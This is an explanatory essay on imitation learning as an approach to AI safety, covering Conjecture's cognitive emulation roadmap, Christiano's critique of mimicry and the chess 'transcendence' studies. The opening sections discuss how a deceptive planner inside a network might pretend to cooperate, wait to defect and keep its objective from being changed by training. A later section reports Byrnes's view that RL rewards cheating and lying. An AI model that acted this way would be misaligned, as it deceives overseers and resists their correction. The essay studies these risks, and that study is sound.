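Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a planner with the right beliefs and a long-term objective appeared, it could not protect itself from training. Some part of the network has to predict what a person would do, and while the planner is pretending, it only approves that prediction. A fixed "yes" would work just as well and would be simpler. The planner's parameters would be more useful if they helped predict people, for example by picking out exceptions. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss, so it would gradually turn the planner into something that helps with prediction.

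The planner could do little to stop this. It can approve the answer or not, and if it doesn't, training corrects it. If the planner depends on 10,000 parameters, it would have to keep the pressure on all of them close to zero, which it can't do with a single yes-or-no choice.

The planner might instead share its parameters with the part that predicts people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learnt to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its training continues with pictures alone, the network gradually gets worse at identifying artists, because its parameters are adjusted only to improve its performance on pictures. They expect planning that doesn't help predict people to fade in the same way.

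Hubinger and colleagues expected something closer to the opposite. Once the planner cooperates completely, its objective makes almost no difference to its outputs, so training puts little pressure on the objective to change. The objective then "crystallises", changing only through random drift or pressure for the network to be simpler or faster. Looking for chances to defect also takes computation, which training would penalise if it favours speed, but the extra computation might be small on a hard task. They also suggest that the planner could make the network brittle, so that any change to the planner's objective would damage performance and training would preserve the objective.

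Who is right depends partly on how the planner is connected to the output. Plain gradient descent pushes a parameter towards better predictions if the parameter influences the output, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore applies only if the planner's parameters have some influence, and it is strongest when the network has no spare capacity. With a lot of spare capacity, the pressure might be too weak to remove the planner before training ends. Many developers also penalise large parameters, which would slowly shrink idle ones, but this penalty doesn't target the planner specifically.

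Cohen and Hutter say their argument is not conclusive. It depends on the network's architecture, and designs that reuse parameters complicate it. They have more confidence in arguments that hold for any architecture, because nobody knows exactly what future AI will look like.

Both replies are much weaker if developers go on to train the model with RL on long tasks. Its actions can then have lasting consequences during training, and Hubinger and colleagues thought a long-term objective was most likely to arise under those conditions. A planner would also help the model choose those actions, so training would favor keeping it.

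## Cognitive emulation: copying how people reason, in parts that can be read

Cohen, Hutter and Hubinger disagree about what a planner might do inside a network that nobody can read. Conjecture would rather not build such networks. In February 2023 it proposed cognitive emulation (CoEm), in which developers assemble an AI from parts they understand. Each part would do a piece of reasoning that a person would do, which would leave much less room for an unknown planner.

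### The February 2023 proposal

Conjecture had the limited goal of building a system whose abilities people could predict and bound. It was not trying to build one with values so good that people could leave it unsupervised. Conjecture did not claim to have invented the ideas, and said that Christiano and others had proposed similar ones.

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how. Most of modern machine learning counts as Magic, and so does a lot of human intuition. The company accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but wanted to keep the amount small and record where it was used and why. Its model was the programming language Rust, which normally prevents programs from misusing the computer's memory. A programmer who needs to work without this protection has to mark that section of code with the keyword "unsafe". If something goes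 wrong with the memory, people know where to look first.

The comparison is slightly too favorable to CoEm. Unsafe sections are usually a small share of a Rust program, and an expert can read them line by line. In a CoEm, most of the reasoning might happen inside a call to a language model, and marking the call would not make that reasoning readable.

Conjecture also wanted developers to know what a system can do before they release it. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model's average error will fall, but not which abilities it will gain. People discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. If developers understood every part of a system, they might be able to predict what the whole could do and stop its abilities from accidentally leaving the human range. Staying within that range matters because people designed laws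 and institutions for beings with human limits.

The proposal includes a test for whether developers have built a CoEm. If replacing the people in any scheme with the developers' systems makes the scheme break or behave very differently, the systems are not CoEms. Suppose a court receives 50 filings a week from human lawyers. Systems that reason exactly as lawyers do, but finish in seconds, could send it thousands, and the court would stop working. To pass the test, developers would have to limit the speed and number of the systems as well as their ability.

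CoEms would also have to be "retargetable", meaning that people could set them to many different tasks. Conjecture observed that humans are somewhat retargetable. Scientists and paid workers take on all sorts of problems, and speedrunners put huge effort into the arbitrary goal of finishing video games as fast as possible. The company expected to copy this flexibility while leaving out most emotions, values and desires.

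That plan fits badly with the aim of making systems safe for the same reasons humans are. A worker who refuses to falsify a safety record may do so out of shame or concern for others, and a system without those feelings would need some other reason to refuse. Three readers who wrote a list of questions for Conjecture also doubted that people are easy to retarget. An employer usually changes a worker's incentives, while the worker's own goals stay much the same.

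On the chess example, one reader, an amateur player, reported looking only a few moves ahead and relying mostly on a feeling for good moves that they couldn't put into words. The reader thought AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that combines a neural network's evaluation of positions with a search through possible moves, played in much the same way. So a machine could be good at chess for roughly human reasons and still be a black box. Conjecture wanted both to copy human reasoning faithfully and to make it readable, but these are different aims where human skill rests on intuition.

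### The five phases of the 2024 roadmap

*An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (Conjecture, July 2023) described what customers might use. Developers would build libraries of "AI macros", reusable routines for tasks a person can do, and users could read and edit them. The developers would use language models sparingly and train them for specific tasks. Conjecture ruled out ever-larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes and systems that learn their whole behaviour from a single training process. If this worked, the main danger would shift from AI pursuing its own goals to people misusing AI. Conjecture had said from the start that CoEm would not stop a malicious or careless user.

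*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) gave much more detail. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two of Conjecture's founders, treat AI as a software engineering problem. They want to run instructions that someone could write down for an intern but that nobody can yet express in ordinary code. They planned to get there in five phases.

The first was Tactics, a platform Conjecture built to handle the databases, logins and servers that kept taking up its researchers' time. A user could write one line asking a language model for a random fluffy mammal, and Tactics would turn that line into a service that other programs could call.

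CTAC (short for Cognitive Tactics) came next. It is a language about halfway between ordinary code and written prompts, and it borrows from Ltac, which mathematicians use to write proofs in the proof-checking program Coq. Ltac's "try" keyword attempts a step and restores the proof to its earlier state if the step fails. A similar command would be useful when a language model makes a mistake partway through a task. Leahy and Alfour also imagined commands such as "reflect", which would make the system examine a record of what it had just done, and "reify", which would turn that record into a reusable routine.

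The third phase aimed to add abilities without making the underlying model more powerful. The example is Voyager, a research system in which the language model GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft only by writing short programs. Voyager stores each program, or "skill", in a library, and later skills can use earlier ones. The system stores what it learns as code that people can read, and the network does not change. People can review a skill before it runs, pause it while it is running, or study the record afterwards.

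Voyager's library got worse as it grew. Sensible skills such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre" were followed by "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would have written a single mining routine and let the user choose the ore, tool and amount. With 10 ores, 4 tools and 5 amounts, a library in Voyager's later style could need 200 routines to do the same job. Anyone who knows the programming language can read one of them, but few people would want to check all 200 or work out how version two differs from version one.

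Leahy and Alfour call preventing this decay the key problem of the third phase. They suggest better debugging tools, stricter rules that let a computer reject faulty programs before running them, and improved measures of complexity. One existing measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent routes through a program. A program with no branches scores 1, and each simple yes-or-no branch adds 1. A one-line program that calls a language model to do the entire job also scores 1, so any measure suited to CoEm would have to account for what the model does.

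Some abilities, such as good prose style or quick judgement, are hard to write as code. For these, the fourth phase would change the model itself through "deliberate teaching". Developers would add one piece of knowledge at a time, check whether and how the model had absorbed it, and undo the change if it had unwanted effects. For example, a model that learns from programmers' comments might also learn about human psychology, which its developers may not want it to know.

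In the extreme version, developers would start from an "empty language model" that had learnt patterns but no facts, then add only the facts they needed. They may not be able to separate the two so cleanly. "Paris is the capital of France" is clearly a fact, but "governments usually sit in capital cities" is both a fact and a pattern.

The final phase was cognitive emulation. Leahy and Alfour wanted to capture techniques that experts mostly pass on by word of mouth, such as mathematicians' tricks for finding proofs, and turn them into software that others could reuse. The experts would understand their own subject better through teaching the system interactively. The roadmap did not explain what human cognition is or how to reproduce it, leaving both questions for "another day".

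When the roadmap appeared, the public could try Tactics and an early version of CTAC, which Leahy and Alfour described as far from complete. Conjecture had built some of the debugging tools for the third phase but had not released them. An empty language model was too expensive to build, so the company was instead studying how to predict what an existing model would learn from extra training. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress on this but called the work highly speculative and gave no measurements. They also said the company had done a fair amount of work on emulation, but gave no results that an outsider could check. The public tools were for writing programs that call language models, so trying them would not have shown whether a system built this way reasons like a person or stays within human limits.

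### Reviewing a contract with such a system

Suppose a company wants to check a supplier's 60-clause contract for £500,000 worth of parts a year. If it asked a chat assistant whether to sign and the advice was wrong, the company would have trouble finding out why. In the kind of system Conjecture described, the company's lawyer would first write down how she reviews a contract, and developers would turn her method into separate steps.

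| Step | What does the work | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the contract into clauses | Ordinary code | The code, and whether any text is missing |
| Give each clause one of eight labels, such as "liability" or "termination" | Language model | The label, but not how the model chose it |
| Find the limit on the supplier's liability and copy the sentence that sets it | Language model | Whether that sentence is in the contract and sets that limit |
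| Compare the limit with the lawyer's minimum | Ordinary code | The rule and the arithmetic |
| Judge whether any wording is unusual | Language model | The reasons the model writes, which may not be what produced its answer |
| Decide whether to sign | The lawyer | The record of all the earlier steps |

Suppose the contract limits the supplier's liability to three months' payments. The code calculates that this is £125,000, compares it with the lawyer's minimum of one year's payments, and warns her that the limit is £375,000 too low. If she thinks the minimum is too strict, she can change one number and know exactly how the result will change. She could also ask a chat assistant to use a different minimum, but she couldn't be sure it had.

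The labelling step can output only one of eight labels, because the surrounding code discards anything else. The model behind it may be able to write malware or a persuasive letter, but the limit holds even if nobody understands the model. The step that comments on unusual wording is much less restricted, because it writes free text, which could mislead the lawyer.

However, limiting a model's output does not make its reasoning human. Conjecture itself said that language models use a logic entirely different from human thinking. The system follows the lawyer's reasoning from one step to the next, but within three of the six steps it relies on a process Conjecture regarded as alien. A complete CoEm would also need parts that reason more like her within those three steps, and the last two phases of the roadmap were supposed to provide them.

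The system can also fail even when every step looks reasonable. Suppose clause 47, under the heading "General", says the buyer's only remedy for faulty parts is replacement. A lawyer would see at once that this limits the supplier's liability. If the model labels the clause "general", the step that looks for liability limits never receives it. The later steps then work correctly on an incomplete set of clauses, and the system misses what may be the most important sentence in the contract.

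Errors like this add up. If the model labels each clause correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will label all 60 correctly only about 55% of the time. The lawyer could catch the mistakes by reading every clause herself, but that is the work she was hoping to avoid. Because labelling is a separate step, she can test it alone, on perhaps 1,000 clauses that other lawyers have already labelled, and replace it without changing the other steps.

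### Objections and replies

Many readers of the 2023 proposal complained that it gave them nothing to evaluate. They asked for one example of an experiment, or one existing system that was both powerful and understandable. One reader said that if people could simply follow the advice to build humanlike systems without Magic, not much of the alignment problem would be left.

Conjecture had said it was withholding technical details because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. This is a fair reason, since a method for building human-level reasoning from smaller parts would also help a company that did not care about the limits. But outsiders could not tell whether Conjecture had a method or only hoped to find one. The roadmap later included plenty of engineering detail, but not on how to emulate human reasoning, so the complaint still applies to that part.

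Conjecture conceded that its approach would be slower than training one large network to do everything. It likened the difference to that between AlphaZero, which learnt chess by playing against itself, and IBM's Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker. One reader thought CoEm resembled the AI that researchers had tried, without much success, to build before deep learning. The closest precedents are hand-built models of human thinking such as Soar and ACT-R. Another reader liked the idea, but guessed that it would take 10 to 15 years and that ordinary methods would become catastrophically dangerous in about five.

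One answer is that CoEm developers can have their systems call existing language models, as the contract system does, so the systems will improve as those models improve. But this puts more Magic in the places where the hardest thinking happens. Leahy and Alfour also assume that society will choose not to head straight for superintelligence. If governments enforced that choice, a slow method could be good enough. Otherwise, a CoEm might be perfectly safe and still do nothing about more dangerous systems that other people built.

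Wei Dai raised the earlier doubt about whether people can keep even corporations well behaved, and also pointed to AI safety organisations that race to build more capable systems and give them to others with few controls. Dai noted that Conjecture's reason for secrecy counted against its claim to know how to build safe human-level systems.

Another reader replied that people have at least improved, since food companies no longer routinely add poisons to food, as Victorian ones did, and medicine now does more good than harm. Conjecture is more cautious in its footnotes than in its main text. In the footnotes, it denies that humans are inherently aligned or would cope with very strange situations, and claims only that we know roughly where human thinking works tolerably well or does limited damage.

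This seems a good enough answer to Dai for a system that reviews contracts in one company. It is much less convincing for society as a whole, because humans of ordinary ability started the race between AI companies. Giving those companies a large supply of obedient humanlike workers could speed up the race. One reader similarly argued that CoEm would add brainpower to the economic system without fixing anything wrong with it.

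A more technical objection is that people may not understand a system even if they can read each of its parts. Leahy and Alfour give an example themselves, in a story from a former employee of the software company Oracle. Programmers could read any line of the code for the company's main database, but there were millions of lines, and nobody understood how it all worked. After changing a single line, they had to run millions of tests, which took days, and thousands of the tests would fail. Leahy and Alfour use the story to make a different point, and they are right that neural networks are even worse, because developers cannot test each part of a network separately.

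People who understand a system today may also fail to predict what it will be able to do later. The three readers who sent Conjecture their questions gave the analogy that someone who completely understood a two-year-old's brain still wouldn't know what the child could do at 30. The problem would apply to a CoEm that kept adding skills to its own library, as Voyager did.

The best reply is that engineers have learnt to manage this kind of complexity when they try hard enough. Leahy and Alfour cite flight control systems and nuclear reactors, where people predict how a design will behave before they depend on it. Small, separate parts make prediction easier, though they don't guarantee success. A library also grows one routine at a time, so a reviewer can reject a bad routine before it runs. Ordinary training changes millions or billions of numbers at once, so a reviewer can't vet each change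 in this way.

This reply depends on the reviewers keeping up. A person might carefully check ten new routines a day, but not a thousand. Leahy and Alfour hoped that AI would eventually do some of the reviewing, under tight constraints. If the AI reviewers were language models, people would again rely on judgements they could not inspect, this time about what the system should be allowed to learn.

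### What became of Conjecture

Conjecture began in 2022 as a London start-up funded by venture capitalists. *A retrospective after 8 months of work* reported that most of the company's efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment, and that its research had found no new methods for making neural networks more interpretable. Under CoEm, developers would make systems understandable as they built them instead of trying to decipher them afterwards.

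Leahy ran the company until 2026. In March of that year he announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. ControlAI is a non-profit that works to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. Leahy had already worked with it to persuade governments to pause the development of human-level AI, the kind of restraint the roadmap assumed. Companies close for many reasons, so the end of Conjecture is weak evidence about whether cognitive emulation could work.

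## The case that exact imitation is the wrong target

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano accepts much of the case for imitation. He considers copying people more sensible than it first appears and answers several common complaints. One is that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve that person's problem. He replies that a predictor can use ordinary problem-solving tools, such as a planning algorithm to predict which plan someone will follow. His own objection is that people and machines have different abilities, so a machine usually can't copy a person exactly, and its closest copy may be a bad one.

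The objection matters little for some tasks. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that much of machine learning already copies people. Object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, and translation systems copy translators. A machine can output the label "cat" exactly as a person would, but getting a robot to move exactly as a person does is much harder.

### A robot that copies only the failures

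Christiano's example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds, whereas it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

If the aim is to resemble the person as closely as possible, the robot should fail every time. The table compares two robots. It counts a slow stack and a quick stack as different actions but treats the failures as identical.

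| Measure | Robot that always fails | Robot that always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it does what the person does in a given trial | 5% | 0% |
| KL divergence, robot first | About 3.0 | Infinite |
| How often an ideal judge, shown one trial, can tell whether the robot or the person did it | 97.5% | 100% |
| Piles completed | None | All |

The failing robot is the better imitator on all three measures of resemblance. If the divergence is calculated with the person first, as in behavioural cloning, it is infinite for both robots, because neither ever does the quick stack that makes up most of the record. That calculation therefore does not favour the robot that works.

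Ignoring speed when comparing the robot with the person works for blocks, but speed is part of the job when a surgeon has to stop a patient bleeding. The designer has to know what the task is for to decide which differences to ignore, and imitation was attractive partly because nobody had to spell that out. Christiano doubts that there is an easy and principled solution.

The example also undermines the claim that a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do. When a system can't meet its objective, its behaviour depends on how it approximates that objective. The user wouldn't want the claim to be true anyway, because the robot should stack blocks slowly, which the person never does. Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction still largely holds, because a robot that drops blocks is not close to taking over the world. But a surgical robot that copied only a surgeon's mistakes would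 still be dangerous.

Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximise either what it infers the person is trying to achieve or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible and the only response that people really understand, but it brings back the risks of maximisation that imitation was supposed to avoid.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a compromise in which the person makes the task easier to imitate. He has in mind systems that are stronger than people in some ways and weaker in others. Such systems might be able to manipulate their users but not imitate them.

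The proposal is a game with three players: Hugh, a human overseer; Arthur, the AI in training; and Eva, another AI that acts as judge. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing a clear explanation, and Eva guesses who produced which result. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always complete the task. In the version with explicit scores, Eva gains a point and Arthur loses one if she guesses correctly, and the reverse if she is wrong.

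In the block-stacking example, Hugh would slow down from three seconds to ten, because his speed would give him away. Arthur would have to avoid failing, because Hugh never fails. Both would end up stacking slowly and successfully, which the robot would not have learnt from the original demonstrations.

The game doesn't reward either AI for effects on the outside world. Hugh alone decides how to achieve the task, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. If Arthur did something catastrophic and Eva recognised that, she would also know Hugh hadn't done it, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it.

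The drawback is that Arthur learns only what lies in the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way to move. More exactly, training fails if Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing the task into a "Hugh" group and an "Arthur" group, where neither can learn any method in the other's group.

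Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells them apart to know what to change. Eva might explain her judgements, or Hugh might learn by trial and error. This takes a lot of human work, so Christiano would involve a person in only a few decisions, chosen at random or because another system suspects a mistake. He suggests in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that ordinary imitation learning already involves some implicit meeting halfway, through the tasks that researchers choose to perform.

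### Copying the surface of expert work

The compromise works only if Eva can tell success from failure. This is easy with blocks, but if she can't tell a correct explanation from one that is fluent but wrong, she would let Arthur pass with either.

Suppose a model learns from experts who answer questions, each time citing a paper they have read. When the model knows the subject but not the paper, it can easily copy the form of a citation but not what made the experts' citations useful. The experts almost never write "I don't know" at that point in an answer, so log loss favours a plausible title. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that "hallucination" is quite a good name for such inventions, because a base model's output is roughly its picture of what the training data looks like.

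Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues measured the problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Many developers were then training small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that these were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues trained their own imitators, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving showed that the imitators had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training examples didn't cover heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and the raters often didn't notice the errors.

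Adding more examples of the same broad kind did not fix this, and factual accuracy sometimes fell. Starting from a larger base model helped much more. Imitation also worked reasonably well when the examples focused on one task, such as answering factual questions. The small models in these experiments were imitating another AI, but they showed the mismatch Christiano described, because they could reproduce the manner of an answer more easily than the knowledge behind it.

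Later work on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's outputs, was more encouraging. In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing long written reasoning from its large R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The same base model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with RL instead.

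So the 2023 result applied to particular models and data, and doesn't show that imitation can transfer only style. Written reasoning steps gave the later imitators far more to learn from than finished answers would have. However, R1 had acquired much of its skill at reasoning through RL, so imitation was passing on, with little compute, methods that a different kind of training had found.

### Imitation and discovery

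Byrnes makes the broader claim that imitation passes on what people already know but doesn't supply the open-ended learning through which people invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he concludes that developers who want that kind of invention will have to abandon imitation as the main source of an AI's abilities, and will lose the safety that came with it.

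Byrnes credits imitation with nearly everything that current language models can do. He illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* with guessed figures for the probability that a model produces a difficult mathematical proof. For an untrained model, it might be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Training on human text might raise that to 0.1%, RL from human feedback to 1%, and RL on problems with checkable answers to 30%. On these figures, imitation raises the probability by 47 factors of ten and RL by about two and a half. Counting this way overstates imitation's importance, though, because someone who needs a proof would care a great deal about the difference between one success in 1,000 attempts and one in three.

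In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes makes the argument about discovery by imagining a language-model-style imitator that watches an RL system teach itself the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The RL system improves by changing its own parameters. The imitator's parameters are fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes while calculating the next move. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this. In practice, Byrnes argues, the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run them, which means the developer is running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

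Byrnes's human example is Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe before and after the month, because people who don't know category theory and people who do have both left plenty of writing. He doubts that a model could imitate the process of learning well enough to build up years of knowledge in a field nobody has written about.

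One commenter answered that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then give it a textbook on the subject. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study, so sentences that were once meaningless begin to make sense. The model's parameters stay the same as it reads and writes, and its notes only give those parameters more text to process, so Byrnes expects it to fail to learn the subject. The commenter thought that RL might teach a model to write explanations it could absorb quickly, and that automating AI research might not require many new concepts.

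According to Byrnes, nobody had run the experiment. Another reader found his reasoning convincing but thought it showed only that transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) can't learn continually while in use, whatever they have imitated. That seems right, because the argument depends on fixed parameters and a limited number of processing steps per word, and a different design might have neither. A discovery by one of today's leading models wouldn't settle the question either, since these models have also had a good deal of RL.

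In *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, Byrnes thinks open-ended progress needs a source of new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and unlimited accumulation of the results. If developers let a model keep updating itself, he worries about the selection step. If the model keeps whatever seems right, he expects its errors to compound. He argues that it has to select ideas by whether they work, and so by their consequences, and that over time this will dilute the influence of human text.

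Byrnes thinks this dilution has begun. Suppose that 60% of a base model's behaviour is nice and stays nice, 5% is nice but would turn into betrayal given the chance, and 35% is rude or incoherent. RL that rewards pleasant answers removes most of the rude behaviour but rewards both nice kinds equally, so their ratio stays at 12 to 1. RL that rewards success on hard tasks also rewards cheating when cheating works, which shifts the ratio towards betrayal. Byrnes accepts that better training could reduce the damage but doesn't know whether it could eliminate it. His evidence that this is happening in current models is thin and rests partly on users' reports that models trained for success on hard tasks lie and cheat more.

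Gillen once believed that a small amount of fine-tuning would leave a language model close to a safe simulator, but now considers that a mistake (*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*). A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* described a more hopeful possibility on behalf of AI optimists. People also choose actions for their consequences, but social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. If a model picks up something like those instincts from human text, it might keep them while it learns to discover things. The commenter guessed that developers would probably make such a system ruthless by accident, unless they knew exactly what they were doing or were extremely lucky. Byrnes's argument doesn't rule out the hopeful outcome, but developers would need some way to stop later training from eroding what the model had copied.

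### Replies in defence of imitation

Byrnes agrees with Cohen and Hutter on more than their conclusions suggest. He says that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't. He is pessimistic because of what he expects developers to build next. A defender of imitation can therefore accept his whole account of discovery and still recommend imitators for work that requires no discovery. A system that reviews contracts doesn't need to invent a new science, and its owner may gladly give up some ability for more predictable behaviour. But this would not stop other developers from building stronger systems.

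Predictability is harder to defend against Christiano's objection, since the block-stacking robot is perfectly predictable but useless. The reply is that the mismatch between imitator and human shrinks as systems improve. Christiano himself thinks imitation is best suited to very powerful systems, because they can succeed at it. Larger base models narrowed the gap in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments, and a language model can already type any sentence that a person can.

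Demonstrators can also help by stacking the blocks with the robot's own arm, which at least ensures that the recorded movements are ones the arm can make. *Against mimicry* warns that people may be worse than existing control software at operating a robot by hand, and suggests letting an AI assist the demonstrator. This is an early form of what researchers now call imitative amplification.

These measures work when the machine lacks practice or the demonstration suits it badly, but they do much less when it lacks something the demonstrator has, such as a surgeon's sense of touch. A larger model will know more of the papers that experts cite, but some questions will still depend on a paper it has never seen, and training on the experts' answers will still favour inventing a title over admitting that it doesn't know.

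## Whether imitation stops at human ability

An imitator can do worse than the people it copies, as Christiano's block-stacking robot does, but it can also do better. Chess is a good game for measuring this because players have ratings, computer programs can evaluate every move, and the website Lichess publishes the records of billions of games. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% of the points in a match.

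### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers to predict the text of Lichess games one character at a time. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. They gave the models neither the rules nor a view of the board. They then rated each model through 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, set to three strengths.

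The ratings depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours the most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays moves at the frequencies it has learnt. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. At 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the 1300 model reached about 1500. Both were stronger than everyone in their data, but only at low temperatures. The 1500 model did not beat its best demonstrators even at 0.001.

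Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator at a temperature of 1, provided that every demonstrator is equally likely to have made each recorded move. With *k* demonstrators, the imitator's average score *R* is simply the average of theirs:

$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{demonstrator}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{demonstrator}_i)$$

If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the imitator finds it 60% of the time.

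Lowering the temperature breaks this link. If *p(a)* is the learnt probability of a move, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_T(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that in some position players choose the best move 60% of the time and split their mistakes evenly among four other moves. A model that has learned these frequencies and samples at a temperature of 1 will also choose the best move 60% of the time. If it instead always picks the most common move, as if the players had voted, it will choose the best move every time, because each mistake accounts for only 10% of the players' choices.

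Now suppose the position contains a trap. Sixty percent of players make the same tempting mistake, 25% find the best move, and the rest divide evenly among three other moves. The mistake is the most common move, so lowering the temperature makes the imitator worse.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move when mistakes are scattered | Chance of the best move when most players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
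| 1 | 60% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 3% |
| Close to zero | 100% | 0% |

Real chess players make both individual and shared mistakes. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine models, each trained on players of a particular rating. They say that playing the 1100 version is more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players than a single one, because the members' individual mistakes tend to cancel out. That version has had a rating of 1510 in rapid chess on Lichess. But some mistakes are common enough that they don't cancel out. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time.

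The gains in *Transcendence* were also much smaller per move than in the example with scattered mistakes. In games against Stockfish's lowest setting, the 1000 model chose the engine's top-ranked move 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 29.6% at 0.001. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the choice of move greatly affected the chance of winning.

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its data had too little variety. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes frequent mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. They found that players' choices in the same position did vary less as the rating limit rose, though they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, mostly near the start or end of a game. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because a small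 network that isn't given the board position might be unable to get much past 1500 whoever it learns from. Low temperatures also suppress the network's own errors, such as illegal moves, so averaging out the players' mistakes may not explain the whole improvement.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested averaging more cleanly, using simulated experts designed to make independent errors. Each expert knew only 20% of a large set of invented facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. Although each expert was usually wrong, the experts made different mistakes, so the correct answer was usually the most common one.

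A model that always takes the most common option is only partly an imitator. Each move is one that people often make, so the behaviour ceiling holds for each move. However, if players find the best move 60% of the time, the chance that one of them finds it 40 times in a row is about one in 750 million. The model's whole games may therefore be unlike any in its data. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result shows a way to remove errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

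The same voting could make an imitator safer. If a few demonstrators would accept human extinction, an imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 has a small chance of acting as they would. Always choosing the most common action removes that risk. But if most demonstrators would make the same moral mistake, an imitator that chooses this way would make it every time.

### Pooling and combining what people know

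Averaging works when people know roughly the same things and make different mistakes. An imitator can gain even more from people who know different things. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer every question in their own field correctly and every question in the other's wrongly. On a test divided equally between the two fields, each scores 50%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote 90% of the text about cryptography, an imitator that samples its answers from that text will score 90%.

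This imitator beats both people at a temperature of 1, which the proof seemed to rule out. The proof assumed that each demonstrator was equally likely to have produced each answer, but here the person who knows the answer usually wrote it. If both people had written equally about both subjects, the imitator would score 50%, as they do.

Abreu and colleagues tested this by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each simulated expert was right about only 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another. The experts wrote mainly about what they knew, and with enough of them, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Pooling experts' knowledge this way can work even when everyone outside a field shares a misconception, as long as the people who know better write more about it.

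A demonstrator's skill can also vary within a single task. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, had a system estimate how good each demonstrator was in each situation, without skill labels. The system then learnt a single policy from each person's strong moments and filtered out the weak ones. This policy could outperform the best demonstrator. Their tests included robot control and chess.

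A system that pools many people's knowledge is still an imitator, but it imitates a population instead of one person. Somebody in the data could have given each of its answers. A faithful imitator might pool less than people expect, because the text so far often reveals who is writing. If the writer is a lawyer, the imitator should make the mistakes that a lawyer would make about cryptography. A user could get around this by phrasing each question so that the right expert would be likely to answer it. This somewhat weakens Cohen and Hutter's reply that an imitator is limited by a human author's ignorance of how to conquer the world, because a model can draw on what thousands of people know, one step at a time.

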